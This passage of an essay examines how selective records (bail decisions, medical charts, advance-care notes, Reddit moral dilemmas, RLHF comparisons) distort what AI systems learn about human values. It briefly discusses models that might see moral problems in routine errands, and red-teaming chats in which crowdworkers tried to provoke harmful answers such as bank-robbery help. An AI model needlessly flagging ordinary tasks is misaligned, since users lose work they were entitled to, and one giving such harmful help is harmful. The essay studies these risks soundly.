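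Unlike weighting, Heckman's model can produce an estimate for kinds of cases that are never recorded. It assumes that these cases follow the same equations as the recorded ones. If people judge routine conduct by different standards from contested conduct, the model's estimates for routine conduct will reflect the wrong standards, and nothing in its output will reveal the error.

### Learning from several decision-makers

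*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2025) shows what an analyst can learn from differences between judges without assuming a normal distribution. It treats the assigned judge as an instrumental variable, which affects who gets released on bail but is unrelated to how risky the defendants are.

Suppose two judges each see 100 defendants with the same recorded facts, assigned at random.

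| | Released | Released and missed court | Possible rate for all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | 80 | 12 | 12–32% |
| Strict judge | 50 | 3 | 3–53% |

Both groups have the same true rate apart from chance, so that rate must lie in both ranges. Here the lenient judge's range falls entirely within the other judge's. When the ranges only partly overlap, combining them gives a narrower range than either judge's data alone.

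An exact answer is possible under a stronger assumption. The lenient judge released 30 more people than the strict judge, and 9 more missed court. If those whose release depends on the judge are as risky on average as all defendants, the rate for everyone is 9/30, or 30%. In general, the estimate is

P(Y | X) = Cov(released and missed court, judge | X) / Cov(released, judge | X)

where Cov is the covariance, a measure of how two quantities vary together, and the judges are represented by numbers. With two judges, the formula reduces to the division above.

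The assumption behind the exact answer is hard to defend. If the lenient judge releases everyone the strict judge would, the 30 people whom only the strict judge would jail are probably in the middle of the risk range. An overall rate of 30% would mean that 18 of the 20 people whom both judges would jail would have missed court if released. If those 20 were only as risky as the 30, 6 of them would have missed court, and the overall rate would be 18%. Chen and colleagues consider the conditions for an exact answer too strong to rely on. They also show how to train a model when only bounds are available, by minimizing the worst error the bounds allow.

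Even when cases are assigned to judges at random, comparing judges may not isolate the defendant's risk. A lenient judge may impose stricter supervision on the people she releases, so that fewer of them miss court than if another judge had released them. The outcome then depends on the judge's conditions as well as the defendant.

Harris County judges differ in more than leniency. When Manchanda and colleagues matched similar cases, the same judge reached the same decision 76% of the time, but different judges did so only about 55% of the time. The researchers' models of two judges disagreed in 94% of cases with defendants aged 24 or younger. Such disagreements help an analyst predict defendants' behavior, because one judge releases people whom another would jail. They help less with learning what judges value, since averaging two judges' decisions might produce a policy that neither would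 accept.

Other records could support similar comparisons if cases were randomly assigned to editors, doctors or moderators, and some of these people recorded more than others. But the method depends on disagreement between decision-makers, and they rarely disagree about routine decisions. If every judge would jail a certain kind of defendant, comparing judges can't show what those defendants would have done if released.

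## Medical records and predictions of what patients want

Doctors, like judges in bail hearings, help determine which facts about a person anyone can observe. A patient may have a high white blood cell count, but nobody will know unless someone orders the test. A medical chart therefore reflects what clinicians looked for as well as the patient's condition. Learning patients' wishes from charts is even harder, because wishes mostly come up in conversation, if at all.

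### What a test order reveals

Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, used the records of 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals to measure how informative the decision to order a test is. For 233 of 272 common laboratory tests (86%), knowing only that someone had ordered the test helped to predict whether the patient would be alive three years later, even after adjusting for age, sex and race.

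They then compared the predictive value of each test's result with that of its timing (the hour, the day of the week and the interval since the patient last had the same test). For 174 tests, the result, the timing or both improved the prediction. Timing did better than the result for 118 of these (68%).

Of the patients whose white blood cell count was normal at 4 a.m., 85.4% were alive three years later, compared with 93.0% of those whose count was low at 4 p.m. and 91.4% of those whose count was high at that hour. Doctors seldom order blood tests in the middle of the night unless a patient is seriously ill, so a 4 a.m. test was a worse sign than an abnormal result.

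Researchers use the term "informative presence" when the existence of an entry in a medical record carries information apart from its content. For example, most test orders predicted lower survival, but orders for cholesterol and prostate tests, which are typical of routine checkups, predicted higher survival.

Agniel and colleagues deliberately kept their models simple and looked at one kind of test at a time. In a model that also included diagnoses and drugs, the timing of a test might not be more predictive than its result. Part of the 4 a.m. effect arises because nighttime tests are mostly for people already in the hospital and because some body chemistry varies with the hour. The data are also about twenty years old, though doctors presumably still order few nighttime tests for healthy people.

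The finding is partly encouraging for value learning. Agniel and colleagues point out that a 4 a.m. order reflects the physician's experience and intuition, tacit grounds that charts usually don't record elsewhere. A system could use time stamps to learn when doctors worry, but it would learn much less from them about patients. The chart may show the same blank whether a patient refused a test or the doctor never considered it.

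A developer who keeps only the patients with the fullest charts gets a less representative sample and will mostly be studying the care of very sick people. *Hidden in plain sight* (Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2014) studied 10,000 patients who had received anesthesia. Those with life-threatening disease had five times as many days with laboratory results as healthy patients, and nearly seven times as many days with medication orders.

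### What notes omit and what they add

In *How accurate is the medical record?* (2020), Weiner, Wang and colleagues sent actors trained as patients to see 36 physicians in the US Department of Veterans Affairs health system. The actors arrived unannounced and secretly recorded the visits. The researchers compared the recordings with the physicians' 105 notes to find out how closely the notes matched the visits.

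The notes omitted 455 findings that had come up during the visits, or about four per note. They also recorded 181 findings that had never occurred, nearly two per note. Ninety percent of the notes had at least one such error.

Omissions from a chart hide things that doctors did or patients said, while invented entries create false evidence of care, from which a value learner might conclude that doctors consider a step worth their time when they actually skip it. Charts contain both kinds of error, unlike the earlier example of 1,000 promises, in which every entry was accurate and only the selection was at fault.

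Payment may explain some of the invented entries. The recordings justified the level 4 billing code for 23 visits, but the notes justified it for 40. The note supported a higher bill than the recording did in 21 cases and a lower one in only 4. Weiner and colleagues caution that their sample was too small and specialized to establish general error rates. *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation* also found frequent omissions in a study of 49 recorded visits by real patients in the same health system.

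Medical records are especially likely to omit the advice doctors give. The review *Are there valid proxy measures of clinical behaviour?* includes a study that compared charts with audio recordings. The charts contained 83% of the blood pressure measurements, but only 31% of the advice to stop smoking and 29% of the counseling about alcohol. They falsely recorded smoking advice in only about 1% of the visits where doctors gave none.

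Suppose doctors see 200 smokers and advise 100 of them to quit. At those rates, the charts mention the advice for 31 of the 100 and wrongly mention it for 1 of the others, so an entry is strong evidence that the conversation happened. The remaining 168 charts don't mention the advice, but 69 of those patients (41%) received it, which makes a missing entry weak evidence that the doctor gave none.

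Patients also explain what they care about in conversations. *How Patient Centered Are Advance Care Planning Notes* starts from the observation that notes about future care often focus on treatment decisions rather than patients' values. It presents a language-model tool that checks notes for nine items, including the patient's goals, fears and valued activities. Without such details, a system might learn that a patient refused a feeding tube but not whether she feared pain, dependence or the cost to her family. Each fear would imply something different about whether she would accept a ventilator for a week.

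### Whether AI note-takers would record more

AI scribes, which listen to a visit and draft the note, could reduce omissions because a longer note takes the doctor little extra effort. But a scribe still has to select what to include, and that selection depends on the note's format and on how developers judge the note's quality.

*Using ChatGPT-4 to Create Structured Medical Notes From Audio Recordings* tested GPT-4 on transcripts of 14 simulated visits. The model was asked to write notes in a standard medical format, with sections for the patient's account, the findings, the assessment and the plan. Two clinical experts listed the key elements of each visit as a basis for scoring. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* rated notes from primary care on seven items. It defined a comprehensive note as one with all relevant information,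 including medical history, examination findings, test results and treatment plans.

Neither scoring method separately scores whether a note records what patients hope for or fear. If a patient remarks that she would rather die than leave her house, a scribe could omit the remark and still score well unless a grader considered it relevant. These methods measure the quality of a note, so they can't establish whether charts written with AI contain more about patients' values than the charts doctors would otherwise have written.

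A better test would repeat the hidden-recording experiment with and without a scribe, and give the actors some values to mention. Hospitals could also keep the full transcript. This would preserve the remark about the house, but it would raise privacy concerns, and even a perfect transcript would omit anything that nobody said aloud.

### A chart with no do-not-resuscitate order

A do-not-resuscitate order tells hospital staff not to try to restart a patient's heart if it stops. Without one, staff normally try, so the absence of an order is easy to mistake for a patient's choice.

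When a medical record contains no do-not-resuscitate order, sometimes the patient discussed the matter with a doctor and asked for resuscitation. In other cases the doctor raised the subject, but the patient expressed no clear wish, so resuscitation remained the default. Often they never discussed it. Ji, Pisciotti and colleagues (2025) note in *Physicians' opinion of patients' CPR decision* that physicians don't discuss resuscitation with every patient and don't consistently mention the patient's prognosis when they do. Because so much conversation goes unrecorded, a patient may even have refused resuscitation without anyone entering the order.

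Suppose a hospital has 100 patients, and doctors discuss resuscitation with the 40 who seem most ill. Each of the 40 who refuses it gets a do-not-resuscitate order.

| | Patients | Would refuse resuscitation | Orders in the chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discussed it with a doctor | 40 | 24 | 24 |
| Never discussed it | 60 | 24 | 0 |
| All | 100 | 48 | 24 |

A system that treats every chart as a record of the patient's choice will estimate that 24% of patients refuse resuscitation, when the true figure is 48%. On the Bradley–Terry scale, it will give resuscitation a lead of about 1.15 over refusal, when the true lead is 0.08. Using only the 40 patients who had the conversation overestimates the refusal rate, at 60%, because doctors approached the sickest patients first.

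If charts had a field for whether the conversation took place, an analyst could at least separate choices from defaults. Weighting could then partly correct for which patients doctors approached, with the same limits as for bail data. The field would take a few seconds per patient to fill in. Its absence affects 76 of the 100 charts in this example.

Differences between groups are also hard to interpret. According to *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025), Black and Hispanic patients in the United States are less likely than white patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders, because of both historical mistrust and cultural differences in what people want at the end of life. A patient who refuses to sign an order because he distrusts the hospital may still not want his heart restarted. A system that treated the whole difference as a difference in values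 could be wrong about him, but if developers adjusted the whole difference away, the system would be wrong about patients who do want more treatment.

Orders that do appear in the chart can be wrong too. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients*, a review, cites a study at several hospitals in which patients' stated preferences for end-of-life care agreed with the orders in their charts only 30.2% of the time. Some patients may have changed their minds after a doctor wrote the order, but that is unlikely to explain most of the disagreement. A system trained to reproduce such orders would learn what hospitals were prepared to do, which often differed from what these patients wanted.

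### How well relatives and simple rules predict wishes

The gap matters most when patients can no longer speak for themselves. People can prepare for this by writing an advance directive, which states the treatments they would want. But Rid and Wendler (2014) point out in *Treatment Decision Making for Incapacitated Patients* that most people never write one. Existing directives often give no clear guidance on the situation that arises. Doctors then usually turn to a surrogate, typically a relative, who tries to make the decision the patient would have made. Ethicists call this standard substituted judgment.

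Researchers test surrogates by asking patients what treatment they would want in hypothetical situations and asking their relatives to predict the answers. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), a review of 16 studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, found that surrogates predicted correctly 68% of the time. Surrogates whom patients had chosen themselves did no better than next of kin, and earlier conversations about the patient's wishes did not improve accuracy.

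The second finding may not hold everywhere. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* includes a 1994 study in which surrogates who had discussed the patient's preferences were considerably more accurate. But *I Wish I Knew*, a study of older couples, cites other work in which such discussions mainly made surrogates less likely to say they didn't know. If so, these discussions can make surrogates more confident without making them more accurate.

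Goldberg, Macis and colleagues (2025), in *Free-Text Responses in a Nationally Representative Experimental Survey*, found that people deciding for someone with dementia often relied on the stage of the disease, their impression of the person's quality of life and their own experiences rather than on the patient's preferences. When a hospital follows a surrogate's decision, the patient's chart may therefore reflect the surrogate's values instead of the patient's.

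Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, compared surrogates' predictions with a simple rule that patients want lifesaving treatment if it offers at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and otherwise don't. The rule was right in 78.5% of cases, and surrogates in 78.4% of the same cases. Both figures are higher than 68%, probably because many of these scenarios were easier, such as ones about the patient's current health or a coma.

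The rule uses nothing from the patient's chart, so missing records may do little harm to its average accuracy in common, familiar situations, but the harm falls on patients whose preferences differ from the majority's. In a national survey that Shalowitz and colleagues cite, 75% of 1,311 adults said they would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. A rule based on that majority is wrong about everyone who disagrees, every time the situation arises. Since preferences differ between cultural and religious groups, these errors will be more common in some groups than in others.

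### The patient preference predictor

Rid and Wendler proposed a more detailed tool, the patient preference predictor. It would start from a survey of a representative sample of the population, with 110 to 130 questions about each person's characteristics, general goals and treatment preferences. The survey would end with 10 to 20 scenarios that specify the patient's level of impairment, the burden of treatment, and the likelihood and duration of each possible outcome.

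A statistical model would then estimate how preferences vary with characteristics such as age, education and religion. For example, a doctor might enter the details of a college-educated 57-year-old woman who is unconscious after a head injury and has less than a 1% chance of recovering the ability to reason and communicate. The model would estimate how likely a patient like her is to want treatment, and her family and doctors could consider the estimate alongside what they knew about her.

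In medical charts, a blank can be mistaken for a choice. A survey avoids this defect, the main one in charts, by having every participant answer the question. But Rid and Wendler warn that people who refuse to think or talk about death may also refuse to take part. These people are the least likely to leave a directive, so the survey could miss the patients for whom doctors would need a prediction. If their preferences also differ from other people's, the data are missing not at random.

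*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) describes the first patient preference predictor built with machine learning. The researchers trained it on the answers of 1,811 Swiss participants in a European survey of health and aging. They built three versions for different situations, and the simplest uses demographic data.

### Learning from one person's own records

*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) opens with the case of S, a 26-year-old woman who suffers a severe brain injury after a cardiac arrest. Six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on a feeding tube. She left no directive, and her husband and parents strongly disagree about what she would have wanted. A population model might predict that most women like S would refuse the tube, but she might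 have been an exception.

They propose to fine-tune a language model on material by or about the patient, which means training an existing model further on that material. The sources could include:

- emails, blog posts, social media activity and treatment decisions in the patient's medical records;
- answers to questions about hypothetical treatments, collected at a checkup or in a waiting room;
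- choices in experiments that make the person trade one benefit against another;
- answers from relatives and friends, probably collected after the patient loses capacity.

The model would predict which treatment the patient would want, how she would want others to make the decision, and how certain and strong these preferences are. Developers could give medical sources more influence by training on them more often than on, say, shopping histories. When Earp and colleagues published the proposal, they knew of no one who had built or tested such a system.

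Each source leaves out different things. Few healthy 26-year-olds write about feeding tubes, and those who do may be reacting to a news story or a death in the family. People also write posts for an audience. Past treatment decisions are closer to the subject, but most concern routine matters such as antibiotics, where the patient took the doctor's advice. If a default in the chart looks like the patient's choice, training on it more often will make the error worse.

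The choice experiments are the most promising source because they could reveal preferences that people cannot report when asked directly. For example, someone might say she values independence above everything but repeatedly choose the treatment that would help her live longer. The experiments create a record where none existed, but only for people who take part before they fall ill, and only about the considerations the designers thought to vary.

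### Tests with language models

Some evidence suggests that language models can predict personal preferences in general. Earp and colleagues cite studies in which models predicted people's film ratings and their answers to new survey questions. They acknowledge that predicting film ratings is very different from predicting decisions about life and death.

*Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* used real answers from people with a history of cancer to generate 50 synthetic patients, each with choices on 48 questions. Every question offered two treatments that differed in expected survival, the chance of long-term survival, limits on health and cost to the patient. In two of the four experiments, GPT-4 had to predict a patient's choices on 20 questions it had not seen.

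Every choice in this design is explicit, so there are no defaults to misread. But the design can only detect how much patients care about the four attributes. If a patient's real worry is that her husband would have to quit his job to care for her, that worry gets no weight because the options never differ on it, like honesty in the earlier example. Synthetic patients may also be more consistent than the people they imitate.

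*The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026) tests how language models use values that a patient has already stated. The researchers gave GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 descriptions of medical cases and added a sentence about what the patient cared about. These sentences covered both extremes of six dimensions, including quality versus length of life, tolerance for risk and sensitivity to cost. Each model had to recommend a treatment and rate how aggressive it was from 1 to 5.

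In a thirteenth condition, the model was told that the patient had stated no specific preferences. This is probably the usual situation for a system that works from charts, and the treatment it then recommends is its own default. If that default is aggressive, patients whose values nobody wrote down will tend to get recommendations for aggressive treatment, just as patients without a do-not-resuscitate order get resuscitated.

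None of these designs has a model infer a real patient's wishes from her own chart and writings, as a personalized predictor would have to.

### Ethical objections and replies

Critics of the original predictor argue that even a correct guess can fail to respect a patient if it rests on her age and sex instead of her reasons. The personalized version largely meets this objection because it uses what she wrote and did. Some critics add that a machine cannot appreciate anyone's reasons. Earp and colleagues reply that nobody objects when a relative accurately reports what a patient recently said, even if the relative doesn't understand why she said it. They also note that many patients cannot explain their preferences.

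The reply is convincing when the predictor has found a clear statement of what the patient wants. It is weaker when the predictor extrapolates from old posts about other subjects, because it is then constructing a wish rather than repeating one, as the relative in the example does.

*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* makes a related objection, summarized in its title ("P4" is short for the personalized predictor). The recording filter suggests one reason to take it seriously. Her family could simply read what S wrote if she had written plainly about feeding tubes, while a model might have too little to go on if she had written only about work and holidays. The proposal is most useful when many scattered remarks bear on a decision and no relative could read them all. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, a later defense, stresses that often no option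 is medically best, so the decision depends on how the patient would weigh the risks and benefits. Scattered remarks could plausibly help with that, but researchers still need to test this.

People may also care how others reach the decision. Some would hate for a machine to search their messages, and some want their family to decide even if the family guesses wrong. Earp and colleagues would make the predictor voluntary and let people exclude particular sources. They cite a survey in which only 21.8% of patients still gave priority to family involvement after learning that surrogates often don't know what patients want.

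Someone who never got around to writing a directive has probably not consented to the use of a predictor either. Earp and colleagues list four options: ask the relatives, use only public information, proceed without consent, or don't proceed. They recommend only following existing law and ethical standards at first. Requiring the patient's own advance consent would protect privacy best, but it would exclude many of the people the tool is meant to help.

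Preferences can also change after the last entry in the record. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their wishes about end-of-life care in ways that were hard to predict. A model of what S wrote at 25 may therefore be wrong about what she would want now, even if it is accurate about her at 25. The article argues that relatives face the same limit, and concludes that a prediction should be only one part of the decision.

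Finally, language models can sound confident even without good evidence, and an exhausted family may defer to them. Earp and colleagues suggest including an uncertainty estimate with each prediction. But to know whether a confidence of 80% is justified, developers would have to compare many predictions with what patients wanted. They could do this for people who answer hypothetical questions while healthy and for patients who recover enough to reply. Doctors need predictions for patients like S because these patients cannot say what they want, and if they never recover, developers cannot check the predictions against their answers.

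## Moral dilemmas collected from Reddit

People describe their own conflicts on the Reddit forum r/AmItheAsshole specifically so that strangers will judge them, whereas medical charts and court files are by-products of other work. The journalist Ilana Gordon writes in *How ‘Am I the Asshole?’ became the internet’s most profound query* that a photographer started the forum in 2013 after a dispute with colleagues over the office thermostat.

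*Mapping Topics in 100,000 Real-life Moral Dilemmas* (Nguyen, Lyall and colleagues, 2022) describes how users of Reddit's r/AmItheAsshole forum judge conflicts. A person posts an account of a conflict, and each commenter can choose one of five verdicts: the poster is in the wrong, the other party is, everyone is, nobody is, or the story needs more information. Readers vote comments up or down. After 18 hours, a bot labels the post with the verdict of the top-scoring comment.

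The forum gives researchers a huge number of real conflicts that are already labeled. Nguyen and colleagues add that posters describe their own experiences to peers, whereas laboratory subjects respond to dilemmas that a researcher has framed. Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2020) chose the forum for *Scruples* partly to avoid the reporting bias that Gordon and Van Durme had described, but the forum also filters what gets recorded.

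### Which conflicts reach the forum

The writer of one post in Scruples had closed the door on a salesperson who had not yet spoken. A friend called this rude, and the writer asked the forum for a verdict. All seven commenters who gave one sided with the writer. The writer probably posted only because the friend objected, and people who do the same thing when no friend is watching have little reason to write about it.

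A conflict therefore reaches the forum only if somebody doubts their own conduct or hears a complaint about it, and then decides to tell strangers. For *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) collected all the dilemmas posted from July to December 2024 and found 22,451. The forum has over 22 million subscribers, so that is about one post per thousand subscribers in six months. Many subscribers may be inactive, but the rest must have made many decisions affecting other people that they never posted about.

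Clear wrongs are rare too. The forum asks for non-violent conflicts, and in *A large-scale investigation of everyday moral dilemmas*, Yudkin, Goodwin and colleagues (2025) think it likely that egregious harms are missing because people post when they are uncertain.

A poster can be unsure about a case that other people find easy. From November 2022 to early April 2023, 72% of the forum's verdicts put only the other party in the wrong and 16% put only the poster in the wrong, according to *amitheasshole flairs*. Yudkin and colleagues found that 24% of posts involved failing to do something that a friend, relative or partner wanted. Commenters condemned this in about 24% of their verdicts, less often than any other kind of conduct. In Priest and Klein's model, cases reach trial because they are close, but many forum posts are easy for everyone except the person who wrote them. A system can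 learn some settled norms from those posts.

The high rate of acquittal may arise because posters leave out what would count against them. The forum asks them to give both sides of the story, but only one person in the dispute writes the account. Posters may instead be considerate people who worry too much, and we can't tell from the verdicts alone which explanation is right.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, tested how much AI models' verdicts depend on the way a story is told. They had a model rewrite 2,939 posts and asked four other models for verdicts. Trivial edits changed 7.5% of the verdicts, not much more than the models' inconsistency from run to run. Changing the narrative voice and removing the forum's jargon, while keeping the conflict the same, changed 24.3%. The verdicts came from models rather than commenters, and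 no rewriting could add facts that the poster had left out. Moderators also told Gordon that some of the stories are fake, "probably more than we'd all hope for".

### What the choice of stories does to the norms inferred

Differences in who posts what can look like differences in values. *Moral Judgments in Online Discourse are not Biased by Gender* (Betti, Bajardi and De Francisci Morales, 2024) analyzes 33,421 posts whose authors gave their age and gender. The odds that commenters blamed the author were 2.2 times as high for men as for women. A system trained on these verdicts might infer that people hold men to a stricter standard.

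Betti and colleagues then matched stories by men with similar stories by women. In 699 such pairs, commenters blamed the man only 6 percentage points more often. In a sample of pairs that human checkers agreed were alike, the difference was 3 points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero, although the sample was too small to rule out a moderate bias. Most of the original gap therefore seems to come from the kinds of stories that men and women post.

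Other distortions may be smaller. Yudkin and colleagues sorted 369,161 posts into 29 types of dilemma, such as broken promises and violations of privacy. They also asked 510 people, chosen to resemble the US population, to describe an experience that had made them worry they were in the wrong. The types common on the forum were mostly common in this sample too (a correlation of 0.73), and the types commenters condemned most were mostly those a separate group of judges considered most wrong (0.68).

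This is good evidence that the decision to post on Reddit distorts the mix of dilemmas only to a limited extent. It isn't evidence about routine conduct, because the researchers asked the comparison group only for things they had worried about, so both samples leave out what people did without stopping to think.

### Scruples, Social Chemistry and Delphi

Three projects from 2020 and 2021 turned such stories into training data for language models. Their models are long out of date, but later researchers have built on the data.

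Scruples contains 32,766 anecdotes posted between November 2018 and April 2019, with 626,714 judgments taken from the comments. Half of the anecdotes have eight judgments or fewer. Lourie and colleagues trained models to predict how the judgments would divide, not just which verdict would win. A prediction of 50% could reflect either high uncertainty about the judgments or high confidence that half of them would blame the anecdote's author. They changed the last layer of their models so that the output could distinguish the two.

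They also paired actions from the posts at random and asked crowdworkers which one was less ethical. In one pair, all five workers said it was less ethical to tell a mother and grandmother to keep a toddler quiet in a library than to put parsley on a roommate's scrambled eggs. Nobody had argued over that comparison, so random pairing can show how people weigh some actions that disputes don't compare. But both actions still came from people who had asked the forum about them.

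In *Social Chemistry 101*, Forbes, Hwang and colleagues (2020) went further toward recovering obvious norms. They gave crowdworkers 104,000 one-line situations and asked them to write the rules of thumb each brought to mind, as if explaining them to a five-year-old. For "punching someone", a worker might write that it is unacceptable to injure a person. The workers wrote 292,000 rules, including that it is rude to run a blender at 5 a.m.

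This method works because even a hard case rests on norms that nobody disputes. Whether you may punch a friend who stole from you is debatable, but the question makes people think of the settled rules against theft and injury. About 30% of the situations came from a collection of everyday stories. The rest came from r/AmItheAsshole, the advice column Dear Abby, and a forum for confessions, so workers had fewer chances to think of norms that seldom cause trouble.

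*Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) presented Delphi, a research prototype that answered a one-line description of an action with a judgment such as "rude" or "understandable". Nguyen and colleagues note that Delphi's training data included parts of r/AmItheAsshole.

### How DailyDilemmas narrowed the filter

*DailyDilemmas* (Chiu, Jiang and Choi, 2024) dropped much of what Social Chemistry had recovered, because it left out actions that nearly everyone would judge alike. Chiu and colleagues wanted to test which values language models favor when values conflict, and they considered the clear-cut scenarios in earlier datasets too easy for newer models. Social Chemistry's workers had estimated how many people would agree with each judgment. Chiu and colleagues used these estimates to pick actions with expected agreement of about 50% or 75–90%.

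GPT-4 then turned each action into a dilemma. For example, calling ahead to reserve a table at a fine restaurant became a story in which the caller could get better service by lying about an anniversary. Staying in a stable job became a story about an employee who discovers that the company is hiding a drug's harmful side effects. The researchers generated over 50,000 dilemmas and kept 1,360, with 80 on each of 17 topics.

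To check that the dilemmas were realistic, Chiu and colleagues took 30 posts from r/AmItheAsshole and found the three most similar dilemmas for each. They judged about half of these 90 dilemmas to be similar to the matching post. The check compares one set of dilemmas with another, so it can't show how often people face a dilemma while doing something routine, such as booking a table.

A test of how models trade one value against another needs scenarios in which values conflict, so none of this is a flaw there. But anyone who builds a difficult test has the same incentive. Once models answer the settled cases correctly, those cases no longer distinguish one model from another, so designers have a reason to drop them. The remaining cases poorly represent what people do and how often they agree.

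### Where models and people diverge

Russo and colleagues tested how well models reproduce the division of opinion on the forum. They first had GPT-4o-mini rewrite their 22,451 posts as plain accounts, then discarded every one that the model still identified as coming from the forum. This left 1,618 dilemmas (7.2%) with 51,776 human judgments.

The researchers asked each of ten models about a dilemma as many times as there were human judgments on it. If 90% of the human judgments and 60% of a model's answers were that the conduct was acceptable, the gap was 0.30. The average gap was 0.25 for the best models and 0.22 for a panel that combined several models. The models' answers were close to the human judgments where at least 90% of commenters agreed. Where commenters split almost evenly, the gap rose to about 0.34 for OpenAI's models and 0.30 for the panel. In these cases even the best models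 often gave the same answer nearly every time, usually that the conduct was acceptable.

Part of this pattern comes from how the gap is measured. A model that always answers "acceptable" has a gap of 0.05 when 95% of people agree with it and 0.45 when 55% do. A person with firm opinions would get the same result if asked the same question 30 times. The gap therefore shows that one model can't represent a divided group, but not that the model's values differ from those of the group's members.

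The reasons models gave are better evidence of a difference between models and people. Russo and colleagues sorted the values mentioned in all the explanations into 60 groups. The ten most common groups made up 81.6% of the models' mentions but only 35.2% of people's. Autonomy accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions, compared with 5.5% of people's.

### Divided groups of confident people

A divided verdict doesn't reveal how sure each person was. In *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026), Chen, Shin and colleagues ran an experiment with 2,159 people and 135 dilemmas from the forum. They chose 105 of the dilemmas from posts where at least 30% of commenters had disagreed with the majority.

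Each participant judged two dilemmas and rated their confidence. Some then saw how the forum's verdicts were split, some saw what share of the commenters on each side sounded certain, some saw both, and a control group saw neither. Everyone then judged the dilemmas again. The researchers counted a judgment as weakened if the person changed sides or became less confident, and as strengthened if the person kept their verdict and became more confident. The last column covers only judgments that started below the highest confidence rating.

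| Information shown | Weakened | Strengthened |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5.3% | 8.6% |
| How certain each side was | 10.6% | 25.6% |
| How the verdicts divided | 15.9% | 25.9% |
| Both | 12.1% | 20.9% |

Among people who saw how the verdicts divided but no arguments, 27.3% of judgments weakened when the person was in the minority, compared with 7.9% when the person was in the majority. A count of other people's opinions was therefore enough to shift some judgments.

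That matters for the forum's own labels because many later readers can see the eventual top comment before they judge. That comment appears on average 14.5 minutes after the post, according to *amitheasshole flairs*. If later readers respond as the participants did, the comments are not independent opinions, and agreement on the forum may be higher than if everyone judged alone.

A dataset that keeps only verdicts also omits how confident people were in them. In the experiment, 2,394 of the 4,318 initial judgments (55%) came with the highest possible confidence, even though most of the dilemmas had divided the forum. A system that treated an even split as a sign that people find a question difficult would often be wrong, because many people find the question easy but disagree about the answer.

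### Do such data make ordinary life look like a run of dilemmas?

The studies show that the forum leaves out most ordinary conduct, that some later datasets select for disagreement, and that the choice of stories can create a false norm, as it did with the verdicts on men. None of the studies tested whether a model trained on such data comes to see moral problems in ordinary situations. GPT-4 found a dilemma in a restaurant reservation only because the researchers had asked it for one.

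Some evidence counts against this risk. Russo and colleagues say that language models train extensively on Reddit, including this forum. Yet the models they tested agreed with people in the clearest cases and underestimated disagreement in the rest. Strimling and colleagues likewise found that models predict Americans' views of everyday behavior very well. These models also learned from a lot of other text, which may have made up for the forum's gaps. The risk is more plausible for a model fine-tuned mainly on dilemmas, or for a small classifier like Delphi.

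A simple, direct test would be to train one copy of a model on forum posts and another on an equal number of descriptions of uneventful situations, then give both the same list of errands and count how often each raises an ethical concern.

Even if the effect is real, there is a good argument for selecting hard cases. Russo and colleagues suggest that people probably depend on moral advice most in the gray area, since most already know it is wrong to steal candy from a toddler. The argument is strongest for a chatbot that gives advice when asked, because its users, like the forum's posters, have already begun to doubt themselves. The training data and the questions the chatbot receives are therefore selected in a similar way.

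It is weaker for an AI agent that acts on someone's behalf. An agent that books tables and answers mail makes mostly routine decisions. It needs to recognize that most of them raise no moral question, and to notice the rare one that does when its user has missed it. To test the first ability, developers could reverse the rule behind DailyDilemmas by taking the actions in Social Chemistry on which workers expected nearly everyone to agree, and checking that the agent handles them without hesitation.

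## Preference ratings used to train language models

On a forum like r/AmItheAsshole, the people in a conflict decide whether to post it for others to judge. A chatbot developer has more control because it can pay people to compare any two answers, including answers to routine requests that nobody would post about. Judgments are still missing from the data at several points, sometimes because nobody asked for them and sometimes because the developer discarded them after collecting them.

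### How comparisons train a chatbot

Developers use people's comparisons of model answers mainly for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (Liu, Ge and Zhu, 2024) divides RLHF into three phases. In the first, the developer trains a language model on examples of good answers. In the second, people compare pairs of the model's answers, and the developer trains a reward model on their choices. In the third, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the model from the first phase.

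According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the standard reward model uses the Bradley–Terry formula. Training reduces a penalty for each comparison:

loss = ln(1 + e^−(score of chosen answer − score of rejected answer))

If the reward model already scores the chosen answer higher by 2, the loss is 0.13 and the scores barely change. If it scores the chosen answer lower by 2, the loss is 2.13 and the correction is large. The formula requires a winner and a loser, so a rater who thinks the answers are equally good cannot record a tie. Direct preference optimization (DPO) has the same limitation because it applies the same formula directly to the language model, without a separate reward model.

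### Which prompts people see and who rates the answers

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected a widely used dataset. Crowdworkers chatted with a model about anything they liked and, at each turn, chose the more helpful and honest of two answers. In a separate task, they tried to provoke bad behavior, such as help with planning a bank robbery, and chose the more harmful answer.

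The judgments about harm therefore came from conversations in which someone was trying to cause it. A worried daughter's question about how many of her father's pills are too many also involves harm, but it would probably have gone into the helpfulness data, where the instructions didn't mention harm. Bai and colleagues also regret asking for the more harmful answer, because it made each conversation worse as it went on. They think the data covered bad behavior thoroughly but were not ideal for teaching good behavior.

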